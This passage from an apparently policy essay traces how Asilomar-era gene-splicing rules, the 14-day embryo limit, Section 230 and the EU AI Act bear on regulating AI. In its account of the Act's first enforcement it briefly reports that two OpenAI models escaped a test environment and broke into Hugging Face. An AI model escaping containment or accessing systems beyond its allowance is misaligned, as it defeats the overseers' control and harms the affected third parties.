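The NIH needed no new law because it made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants, and most academic biologists depended on public money. Universities had to set up their own biohazard committees, and many researchers without federal grants followed the guidelines voluntarily. Parson ranks control through research funding among the strongest types available.

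The advisory committee could also revise the rules without going back to Congress. In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. Around the same time biologists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and plants. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove them, so an animal gene that ended up in a bacterium would probably do nothing. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, and Grace reports that by 2015 they put few constraints on this research.

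The rules therefore lasted and also changed as people learned, which the earlier discussion of durable policies suggested would be hard to achieve. But the NIH could have relaxed them sooner. An Asilomar panel had already estimated how unlikely the laboratory strain was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb the estimate. Similar reasoning prevailed only two years later.

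The experiments that seemed most dangerous were also the ones that could show whether they were, so a permanent ban would have prevented anyone from finding out. Graded containment let much of the work continue under conditions that reduced the damage a mistake would do. This approach is close to the small-scale trials that Gans and others recommend for AI.

None of the disasters discussed at Asilomar has happened. While the strict rules were in force, this could have meant either that the rules worked or that there was nothing to prevent. Scientists have since used the technique on a vast scale under much looser rules, which suggests that the original danger was small. Fredrickson argues that it would be unfair to judge the participants by this, because they could not have known it in 1975.

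### Cambridge and Congress

The guidelines applied to people who took federal money, and the scientists who wrote them had not consulted the people living near the laboratories. In June 1976, the month the NIH issued the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper article that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in his city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Vellucci, who had long picked fights with Harvard, held public hearings and asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He was particularly concerned about what might go down the drains.

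The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood groups. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council agreed and banned P4 work. Some biologists complained that the rules put them behind colleagues elsewhere. The city's health commissioner replied that if they lacked organisms safe enough to work with, that seemed like "a motivation to create them".

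Cambridge is good evidence that people without scientific training can deal with a technical risk. After months of study, the residents reached a conclusion fairly close to the scientists', but they had weighed the neighbours' interests as well as the researchers'. The city also had legal powers that the NIH lacked, because Massachusetts towns can act against anything they judge harmful to public health.

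Members of Congress drafted and debated bills to regulate laboratory research, but none became law. Cohen was among the scientists who campaigned against legislation. Because no bill passed, no federal rule for recombinant DNA bound private companies, which took no NIH grants. This mattered more as the technique spread, since commercial work soon made up 95% or more of its use. The academics reasonably worried that Congress might write rigid rules, but the grant conditions they preferred did not apply to these companies.

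### What the rules cost, and who gained

The evidence on delay comes from individual cases and provides no overall figure. The moratorium lasted about seven months. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or in New York until their own was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist trying to copy the insulin gene, took his experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory with P4 containment.

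Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how the race to copy the insulin gene strained the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, put rat insulin genes into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) that the NIH had not yet certified for use. After discovering the mistake, his laboratory kept working with the results and only later destroyed them. A writer who observed Boyer's laboratory at the same university at the time wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

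Boyer had founded the company Genentech in April 1976. He did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he hired chemists to build a human insulin gene from scratch. The NIH's strictest rules covered unknown fragments of natural DNA, which an artificial gene did not contain. Genentech's scientists produced insulin in bacteria in September 1978, before the NIH relaxed its guidelines, and the company soon had a contract with the drug maker Eli Lilly. Yi argues that without Asilomar, someone else might have produced insulin this way first.

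The rules steered the technology by pushing a company towards a method that avoided the hazard the NIH was worried about. They may also have changed which company led the industry. Nobody at the NIH had planned this. It happened because the rules restricted a source of danger but left people free to make the same product another way.

The industry's later growth around Boston is harder to interpret. When Biogen, a company that Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980, it considered towns with no rules on recombinant DNA. It chose Cambridge, partly because, as an internal document put it, "the battle […] has been fought" there. The company helped to revive the city's ordinance, which the council had repealed by accident in 1978. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full permit review every year, which could have closed a plant after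 the company had spent millions of dollars on it.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting to question the plan, and the city seemed ready to ban the work. The company then tried Boston, where it met more protests, and ended up in Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked Cambridge for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process before they would lend or lease to it. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had passed rules of their own, and Greater Boston had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

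Scheffler concludes that local rules helped the industry by making business conditions predictable. The company documents support this, but Biogen's scientists also insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, which would have drawn firms to Cambridge anyway. In California, Genentech chose a town where it expected less trouble, and the industry there grew quickly too. The safer conclusion is that companies could live with strict rules if they knew what the rules were, and that they worried more about a sudden ban.

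### What the scientists left out

Historians still argue about whether Asilomar deserves its reputation. In a speech covered in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos said some people remember it as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist exercise that shut people out.

Critics who call the Asilomar conference elitist have plenty of evidence. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military use. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, another MIT biologist, who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but decided not to. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter calling for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed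 it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent, and thinks he would have improved the discussion.

Some scientists at Asilomar had commercial ties to the research, though the agenda did not cover them. In November 1974 Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer, both of whom had signed the call for a moratorium. Berg knew about the application and feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety. When a former collaborator asked Cohen about the patent during the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it.

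Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, makes a broader criticism in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, arguing that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. In his view, this protected their independence in the short run but eventually bred "reactive distrust". The hostile meetings in Somerville and Boston fit his account, but the scientists' own earlier fear is another explanation. One Somerville alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel about something that had frightened the experts themselves five years earlier. Greater openness at Asilomar might have increased trust in the scientists, but it would not have made the danger sound smaller.

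Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants had three and a half days, and Baltimore told them there was no one else to turn to if they failed to reach a consensus. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the 1975 meeting with the 2025 anniversary conference, where 300 people from 25 countries discussed everything from bioweapons to AI. They published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of those voting. The scientists in 1975 made a commitment of their own, which the NIH could turn into rules, while the participants in 2025 asked other people to act and promised nothing that a regulator could adopt.

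Defenders of the conference also respond to the criticism about weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the conference. Governments were already dealing with biological weapons through this treaty, and a meeting of biologists could not have bound an army.

The organisers have no comparable defence for leaving out commerce. They knew that the technique had commercial value, yet they designed rules for university laboratories, and Congress never passed rules for commercial work. Leaving out ethics seems easier to defend, since the residents of Cambridge did the same. Their board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside its task. Both groups could decide how to do an experiment safely without deciding whether people should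 redesign living things.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain faced a question of the second kind after Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a laboratory, and Parliament had to decide whether scientists could experiment on them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) uses newly released government files to reconstruct how the committee reached its answer.

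Opponents of abortion wanted no embryo research, while many scientists wanted to continue it. Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, helped Warnock find a compromise. A faint band called the primitive streak appears about 14 days after fertilisation and marks where the body will form. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins. The committee's 1984 report proposed allowing research up to 14 days under licence and making it a crime after that. Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research in some way. Parliament still adopted the limit in 1990, and many other countries followed.

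The limit was a compromise and was not dictated by biology. It allowed research while respecting people who disagreed about when an embryo acquires moral status. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a Line in the Sand Limiting Human Embryo Research* found that the limit was never meant to mark that moment. A limit set in days also has a practical advantage over a principle, because an inspector can check it.

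The NIH guidelines, by contrast, dealt with how dangerous an experiment was. New evidence could answer that question, so it made sense to let a committee change the rules. More evidence would not settle how much respect a human embryo deserves. A rule on embryos that officials could easily relax would have reassured nobody, and only Parliament could change the limit.

Verity Harding, a former British government adviser who later worked on policy at Google DeepMind, uses this history as a precedent for AI in her book *AI Needs You*. She told TIME that AI is too important to leave to the AI community alone, and the Warnock committee fits that argument well because a philosopher chaired it. The history also suggests that a firm limit can give researchers and companies certainty. Franklin finds that regulation gave British biotechnology a permissive but "stable and predictable" setting, while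 the United States had a patchwork of state laws. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) credits the rule's clarity and stability with winning public trust.

But for most of its history the limit barely restricted scientists. In 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days, and nobody did until about 2016. For a quarter of a century the law banned experiments that were impossible anyway, while protecting the research on younger embryos that opponents had hoped to stop. Its success shows that a limit is easier to agree on before anyone wants to cross it, but is weaker evidence that a limit will last once it blocks research that scientists want to do.

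That test has now begun. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day rule in 2021, according to a report for a Chinese science newspaper (许, 2026). Many biologists want to study the two weeks after day 14, when the spinal cord and other organs begin to form and many birth defects arise. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an influential British ethics body, recommended a new limit of 30 days. Researchers going beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific time limit for each project, and the regulator would write it into their licence. Parliament would fix the outer limit, and experts would make smaller adjustments within it.

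Parliament may not agree. Hurlbut objects that useful knowledge is not enough to justify crossing an ethical line, since nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain for research, even with the person's consent. A later limit would also be hard to choose. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes the legal scholar Henry Greely, who wrote in 2016 that he saw no later line that most people would accept. The Nuffield Council's working group also considered 56 days but found less public support for it. If the limit moves whenever scientists reach it, people may doubt that it is a limit. Still, the 14-day limit has held for ten years since scientists became able to break it, longer than frontier AI models have existed in anything like their present form.

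### What differs for AI

The biologists of 1975 could agree on a pause partly because so few of them did gene splicing. Microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this work then, and that the tools have since become cheap and widespread. Few organizations have frontier AI at first too, but published weights let it spread much faster than gene splicing did.

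Public funding made a bigger difference. The NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold grants, but the federal guidelines did not bind Genentech and Biogen. Similarly, companies build nearly all notable AI models, and losing a research grant would hardly affect most of them. To have similar power over AI companies, a government would have to pass a law or control something they need, such as chips.

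A delay also did less commercial harm in the 1970s. The companies that would race to make insulin did not yet exist when the moratorium began, and early biotechnology companies often expected to wait a decade or more for a product, so a delay of some months cost them little revenue. AI companies can sell a model as soon as it is ready. The moratorium of 1974 and 1975 lasted seven months, which is longer than open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones, so a company that paused alone for that long could lose its whole lead.

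The race to make insulin shows how quickly competition can weaken a voluntary rule. Within two years of Asilomar, scientists competing over this single product at a university with federal grants were using material the NIH had not yet approved.

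## The internet in the 1990s: an early decision not to regulate

American officials restricted gene splicing before it had harmed anyone. Twenty years later, at an equally early stage, they decided to leave the internet mostly alone. Even that required an act of Congress, because courts would otherwise have applied ordinary libel law to websites.

### Section 230

In American libel law, a newspaper is responsible for whatever it prints, while a bookseller is responsible only for libels it knows about. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller because it did not review what people posted. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, another online service, like a newspaper because it screened its message boards and removed offensive posts. Moderating posts therefore exposed a service to more liability than leaving them alone. Masnick (2019), in *Don't Shoot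 the Message Board*, quotes Congressman Chris Cox recalling that he read about the Prodigy case on a flight to Washington and had outlined a bill by the time he landed.

Congress passed the measure in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its title in the U.S. Code is *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provided. A second clause protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. A site can therefore leave a post up or take it down without much legal risk, while the post's author remains liable for it. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright and other intellectual property, or the privacy of communications. Section 230 preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with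 it.

A court soon made the protection broader. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone advertised T-shirts joking about the attack on a message board run by America Online (AOL). The advertisement gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. He received death threats, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. He never sued the person responsible, and said AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify them. He sued AOL instead, arguing that it was like a bookseller who knew a book contained a libel and kept selling it.

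Zeran lost. The appeals court's opinion, *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (Wilkinson, 1997), held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran's complaints. Wilkinson, the court's chief judge, reasoned that if complaints made a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one quickly and decide whether the post was libellous. Since it could be sued for leaving a post up but not for removing it, it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about.

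A critique on the legal website FindLaw, *Zeran v. AOL*, objects that Wilkinson found a broad aim of promoting free speech in a law meant to encourage screening. The statute lists both aims, so his reading had some basis, but Congress had not clearly chosen it. Congress had removed the penalty for moderating a message board, and the *Zeran* decision also protected sites from liability when they ignored complaints about a libel.

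### The Framework of 1997

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which applied the same approach to online business. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary laws simple, predictable and minimal. President Clinton directed every federal agency to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the Framework as a government commitment not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

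The officials' reasons resembled the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. They expected technology to change so fast that rules would be outdated by the time they took effect. They thought it would be hard to write a policy on electronic payments that was "both timely and appropriate", and preferred to watch individual experiments.

They also understood that early choices can be hard to reverse, so they wanted governments to agree quickly to keep online trade free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". They gave less thought to the interests that might form to protect an absence of rules.

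The Framework supported a role for government in some areas, including securing strong copyright treaties and acting against online fraud. On privacy, the administration supported self-regulation by companies, but said that if this failed to provide effective protection, "we will reevaluate this policy". It set no date for doing so and did not say what would count as failure.

### Whether the law built the industry

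American companies came to dominate the internet in most of the world outside China, and defenders of Section 230 credit the law for much of this. Masnick tried to measure the law's effect by comparing the United States with Europe. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive, agreed in 2000, also protects sites that host other people's material, but a site can lose this protection if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up. This is close to the rule Zeran wanted. The table gives Masnick's figures for social media, e-commerce and cloud computing companies founded from 2000 to 2014, with percentages calculated from them.

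| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27,538 | 12,381 |
| Raised over $10 million | 2,680 (9.7%) | 466 (3.8%) |
| Raised over $100 million | 410 (1.5%) | 47 (0.4%) |

An American company was about 2.6 times as likely as a European one to raise over $10 million, and about 4 times as likely to raise over $100 million. Masnick mistakenly concludes that it was five times and nearly ten times as likely. Those are roughly the ratios between the numbers of American and European companies that raised these amounts, and they don't account for the United States having more than twice as many companies overall.

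Masnick also estimates that Section 230 doubled or tripled investment in American platforms. Between 2005 and 2007, they received four to six times as much investment as European ones. He halves this ratio because American venture capital was about twice as large overall, and he attributes the rest to liability law. But the rest includes the effects of every other difference between the two regions. An American company could reach a huge market in one language. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join, could then turn an early lead into a lasting one. Once Europeans were using Facebook, investors had little reason to fund a European copy, so American success reduced the European figures. Many of the online shops and cloud companies in his count also host little that their users write.

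Another of Masnick's comparisons, of music-streaming companies, fits his theory better. The United States and Europe have similar copyright rules, since American law also requires a site to remove material after a valid complaint. European music-streaming companies raised $900 million from 2000 to 2014, while American ones raised just over $300 million. Europe could evidently finance large internet companies, although much of the money went to Spotify and Deezer. Masnick also found that stronger protection made no noticeable difference in countries with few internet entrepreneurs, which suggests that liability rules matter only where founders and capital already exist.

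The most careful study of how liability affects investment is about copyright. Lerner's *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2017) examined an August 2008 ruling that let the cable company Cablevision record programmes for customers on its own servers. The ruling made it legally safer to store other people's material remotely, but only in the United States. Lerner compared cloud companies' share of all venture capital for information technology in the United States and the EU, before and after the ruling. The EU share rose by about 0.6 percentage points, from 1.2%, and the American share by about 3.2 points, from 3.2%. He attributed the difference of 2.6 points, or about $730 million of extra investment over two and a half years, to the ruling. Other versions of the calculation put the figure as high as $1.3 billion.

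As a check, Lerner ran the same test on internet companies in general, which the ruling should not have affected, and found no increase. But EU cloud companies had been receiving only about $7 million a quarter, so a few deals could change the comparison. The financial crisis also struck within weeks of the ruling. Actual American investment rose by only about $540 million in total over the period, so all his estimates imply that it would have fallen without the ruling. That is plausible in a crisis but hard to verify. A trade association of technology companies paid for the study.

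*Lost in the Clouds*, by Borek, Christensen and colleagues, extended this work to court rulings in France and Germany and again found that the scope of copyright had a significant effect on investment. Legal certainty therefore probably attracts investment, but these studies don't show how much Section 230 attracted.

A more relevant comparison is Germany, which passed a law in 2017 requiring large websites to remove illegal content quickly. The Copia Institute's *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation* (2023) found that investment in German social media companies then appeared to fall well below the levels in Britain and France. Comparing neighbours avoids some of the problems of comparing Europe with America. But the industry backed this report too. The law also applied to large sites, while venture capital goes mostly to young companies.

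China is harder for defenders of Section 230 to explain. Its government holds platforms responsible for what their users post, yet Tencent and Alibaba became two of the world's largest internet companies. They had a huge home market, plenty of capital and protection from American rivals. Internet companies can evidently become giants without legal immunity, though the Chinese ones censor heavily.

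American companies' experience also counts against Wilkinson's fear that acting on complaints would be an impossible burden. They have handled copyright complaints at home since 1998, and they operate in Europe under a similar rule for other material. Section 230 may have affected what sites were willing to host, and small companies that could not afford lawsuits, more than it affected whether the United States produced large internet companies.

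### Harms and attempts at revision

When Congress passed Section 230, the typical problem was a libel on a message board. Later, websites carried advertisements for victims of sex trafficking, adults used games and social networks to reach children, and people posted intimate pictures of others without consent. Platforms also began to choose what each user saw. Holmes (2023) notes in *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations*, a report for Congress, that judges were still deciding such cases under a text mostly unchanged since 1996. Section 230 often stopped victims from suing a site, though it did not cause all these harms and prosecutors could always bring federal charges.

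Congress first substantially cut Section 230's protection in 2018, 22 years after enacting it. It declared that the law "was never intended" to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution or help traffickers advertise. The amendment lets trafficking victims sue sites under federal law, and lets states prosecute sites for conduct that breaks federal laws against sex trafficking or promoting prostitution. Even this narrow change had disputed effects. According to Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (2025), a 2024 bill would have ordered a study of concerns that the amendment had led to the closure of websites sex workers used to screen clients and stay safe. The bill expired without passing.

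Lawfare lists many other proposals. Politicians can agree that the law is bad and still prefer it to each other's replacements, which is why so much dissatisfaction has produced so little change. One bill from 2025, for example, would protect sites only when they remove unlawful material, which would encourage them to leave more up. Another would let people sue large platforms that knowingly host false information about how to vote, giving those platforms a reason to remove more.

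Lawmakers have agreed to address a few specific harms. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent, but it did not change Section 230. In June 2026 the House passed a bill on children's safety and privacy online, which key senators opposed as too weak, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. The two chambers also disagreed about whether social media companies should have a legal duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

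In November 2026, supporters of a bill to let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms were still trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The Senate had passed a separate bill on sexual deepfakes in January, but the House had not taken it up.

The courts expanded Section 230's protection in 1997, and by 2026 they were narrowing it while Congress was still debating. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the law is a defence against liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued, so thousands of lawsuits against social media companies could go ahead. Masnick and Beadon argue in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, that this removes the law's main benefit, which was to end weak cases before they became expensive.

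The Clinton administration promised to reconsider its policy on privacy, but this led to no general federal law. Congress protected young children's data in 1998, but broader bills repeatedly failed. In 2026 House Republicans proposed the SECURE Data Act, which would replace the privacy laws of 22 states with a national standard. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that opponents considered the bill weak and said it favoured companies over consumers.

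The two cases show that inaction can last as long as a rule. Officials do not have to renew a decision not to regulate, but changing it takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature. Meanwhile, companies build their businesses on the existing law, and, as Callander argues about AI, a growing industry becomes better able to defend it. The NIH could revise its guidelines on gene splicing much more easily because a committee was in charge of them.

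States could pass their own privacy laws because no general federal law stopped them, but Section 230 blocked state laws that conflicted with it. Passing no law therefore leaves more room to correct mistakes than passing a law that forbids others to act.

### Lessons for AI

People who want to leave AI unregulated often argue that the United States led the internet because it regulated less than Europe. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for the privacy bill, drew a similar contrast at its hearing in June 2026. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate," he said, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). China's internet industry counts against this argument because it grew under strict rules on what people could say.

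People who want early rules tend to cite privacy. A blog post, *The Best Time to Regulate A.I. Is Today*, describes a pattern in which companies first say a technology is too new to regulate, and later say regulation would destroy jobs. Its author thinks the failure of self-regulation on privacy is a reason to set principles for AI now, but does not claim to know what those principles should be.

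Privacy is the stronger example for advocates of early rules. Nobody could have written a sensible law on recommendation algorithms in 1996, because hardly anyone foresaw them. But officials knew about the danger to privacy in 1997, and the Framework mentions that the European Union already had a privacy law. Officials could have let companies try self-regulation until a fixed date and given an agency the power to step in if it failed.

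Section 230 is also a poor model for doing nothing about AI, because it took away a liability that companies would otherwise have had. It covers information that someone else provided, and under the statute anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. A company whose chatbot writes a libel would therefore struggle to claim that the words came entirely from someone else. If Congress passes no law on AI, companies will still face ordinary lawsuits, so Congress would have to give them a new protection to repeat the policy of 1996.

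Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, points out that the internet and frontier AI also differ in who built them. The internet began in 1969 as a Defense Department project linking four university computers, and for two decades public agencies set its research agenda and technical standards. The private companies that came later built on foundations that the government had designed and understood. Private companies built frontier AI with their own money, so officials have less influence over it and know less about where it is going.

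Kim probably overstates how much control public foundations gave the government. Knowing how data travelled between computers did not help officials decide what Facebook should recommend to teenagers. But Kim's point about knowledge is sound, because in 1997 the government could understand the internet's basic design without regulating it. If it doesn't regulate AI, it may not learn how companies train and test their models unless they choose to disclose this. Kim therefore wants governments to set transparency standards for training and testing, even though private companies will keep building the models.

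## The European Union's AI Act: a broad law written while the technology changed

The European Union has taken nearly the opposite approach to AI from the one Washington took to the internet. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed one set of rules for AI across the whole economy. The draft grouped AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and could sell most other AI software as before.

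The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It set rules according to how AI is used, but the developer of such a model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to rank job applicants, so few of the rules applied to the developer.

### Redrafting after ChatGPT

A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text. They were still working on the AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament voted to add duties for developers of the large models behind such products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that these developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a young AI company that hoped to catch up with American competitors. The negotiators compromised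 in December 2023 on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

This slowness had one benefit. If the EU had passed the law by the middle of 2022, it would have covered hiring software but not the models that now cause the most concern. But the negotiators had only about a year to write rules for a technology that had just surprised them. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls the Act an important step but raises the concern that it came too early and could commit the EU to a form of regulation that doesn't suit how AI develops. It also argues that governments are moving too slowly. These criticisms are compatible because the right time to regulate can differ from one danger to another.

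### What a frontier developer must do

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

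The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

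A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the size of the training run. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the legal test is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold stays at 10^25 even as improving technology raises that standard.

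Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among these risks. The Act therefore requires more than a transparency law such as California's, but it doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

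The Act describes these duties in general terms. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to supply the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow the safety and security chapter divide risks into measurable tiers and state which level they would find unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that the Code gives companies too little guidance on turning these requirements into a working system. In practice, each company has a good deal of freedom to decide how much risk to accept.

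Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more scrutiny, as Euronews (2025) reported. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer, an important gap because Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models.

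A developer that breaks the rules can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, order the developer to fix a problem, or have the model taken off the European market. For a company with many European customers, losing the market could cost more than the fine.

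### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An incident in July 2026 showed how weak a duty can be before it can be enforced. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then. The break-in may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, but officials would want to hear about such an event before it became public.

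The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has seen the process firsthand but has an interest in it. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative and says the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

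The Office has strong legal powers but few people to use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, but it first met only around the time enforcement started.

National governments, which enforce most of the rules on how people use AI, were further behind. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had done so. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace and funding of enforcement. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict AI rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology,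 said that the EU would keep enforcing the Act despite American opposition to international regulation.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, before the rules on high-risk uses had begun to apply, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing them. The proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table shows what happened to the main dates.

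| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
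| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

According to the amending law, the postponement was needed because standards and regulators were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves standards bodies to work out what a company should measure. Those bodies were late, as were the Commission's guidance and many of the national authorities. These delays made compliance a heavier burden than expected, according to the law, which gives no figure.

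There was also political pressure to loosen the rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had described a European drift towards deregulation in 2025. It cited the growing influence of right-wing parties and pressure from the Trump administration. The Commission had already dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. The official and political explanations can both be true. The standards were late, but politicians keener on the rules might have tried harder to finish them.

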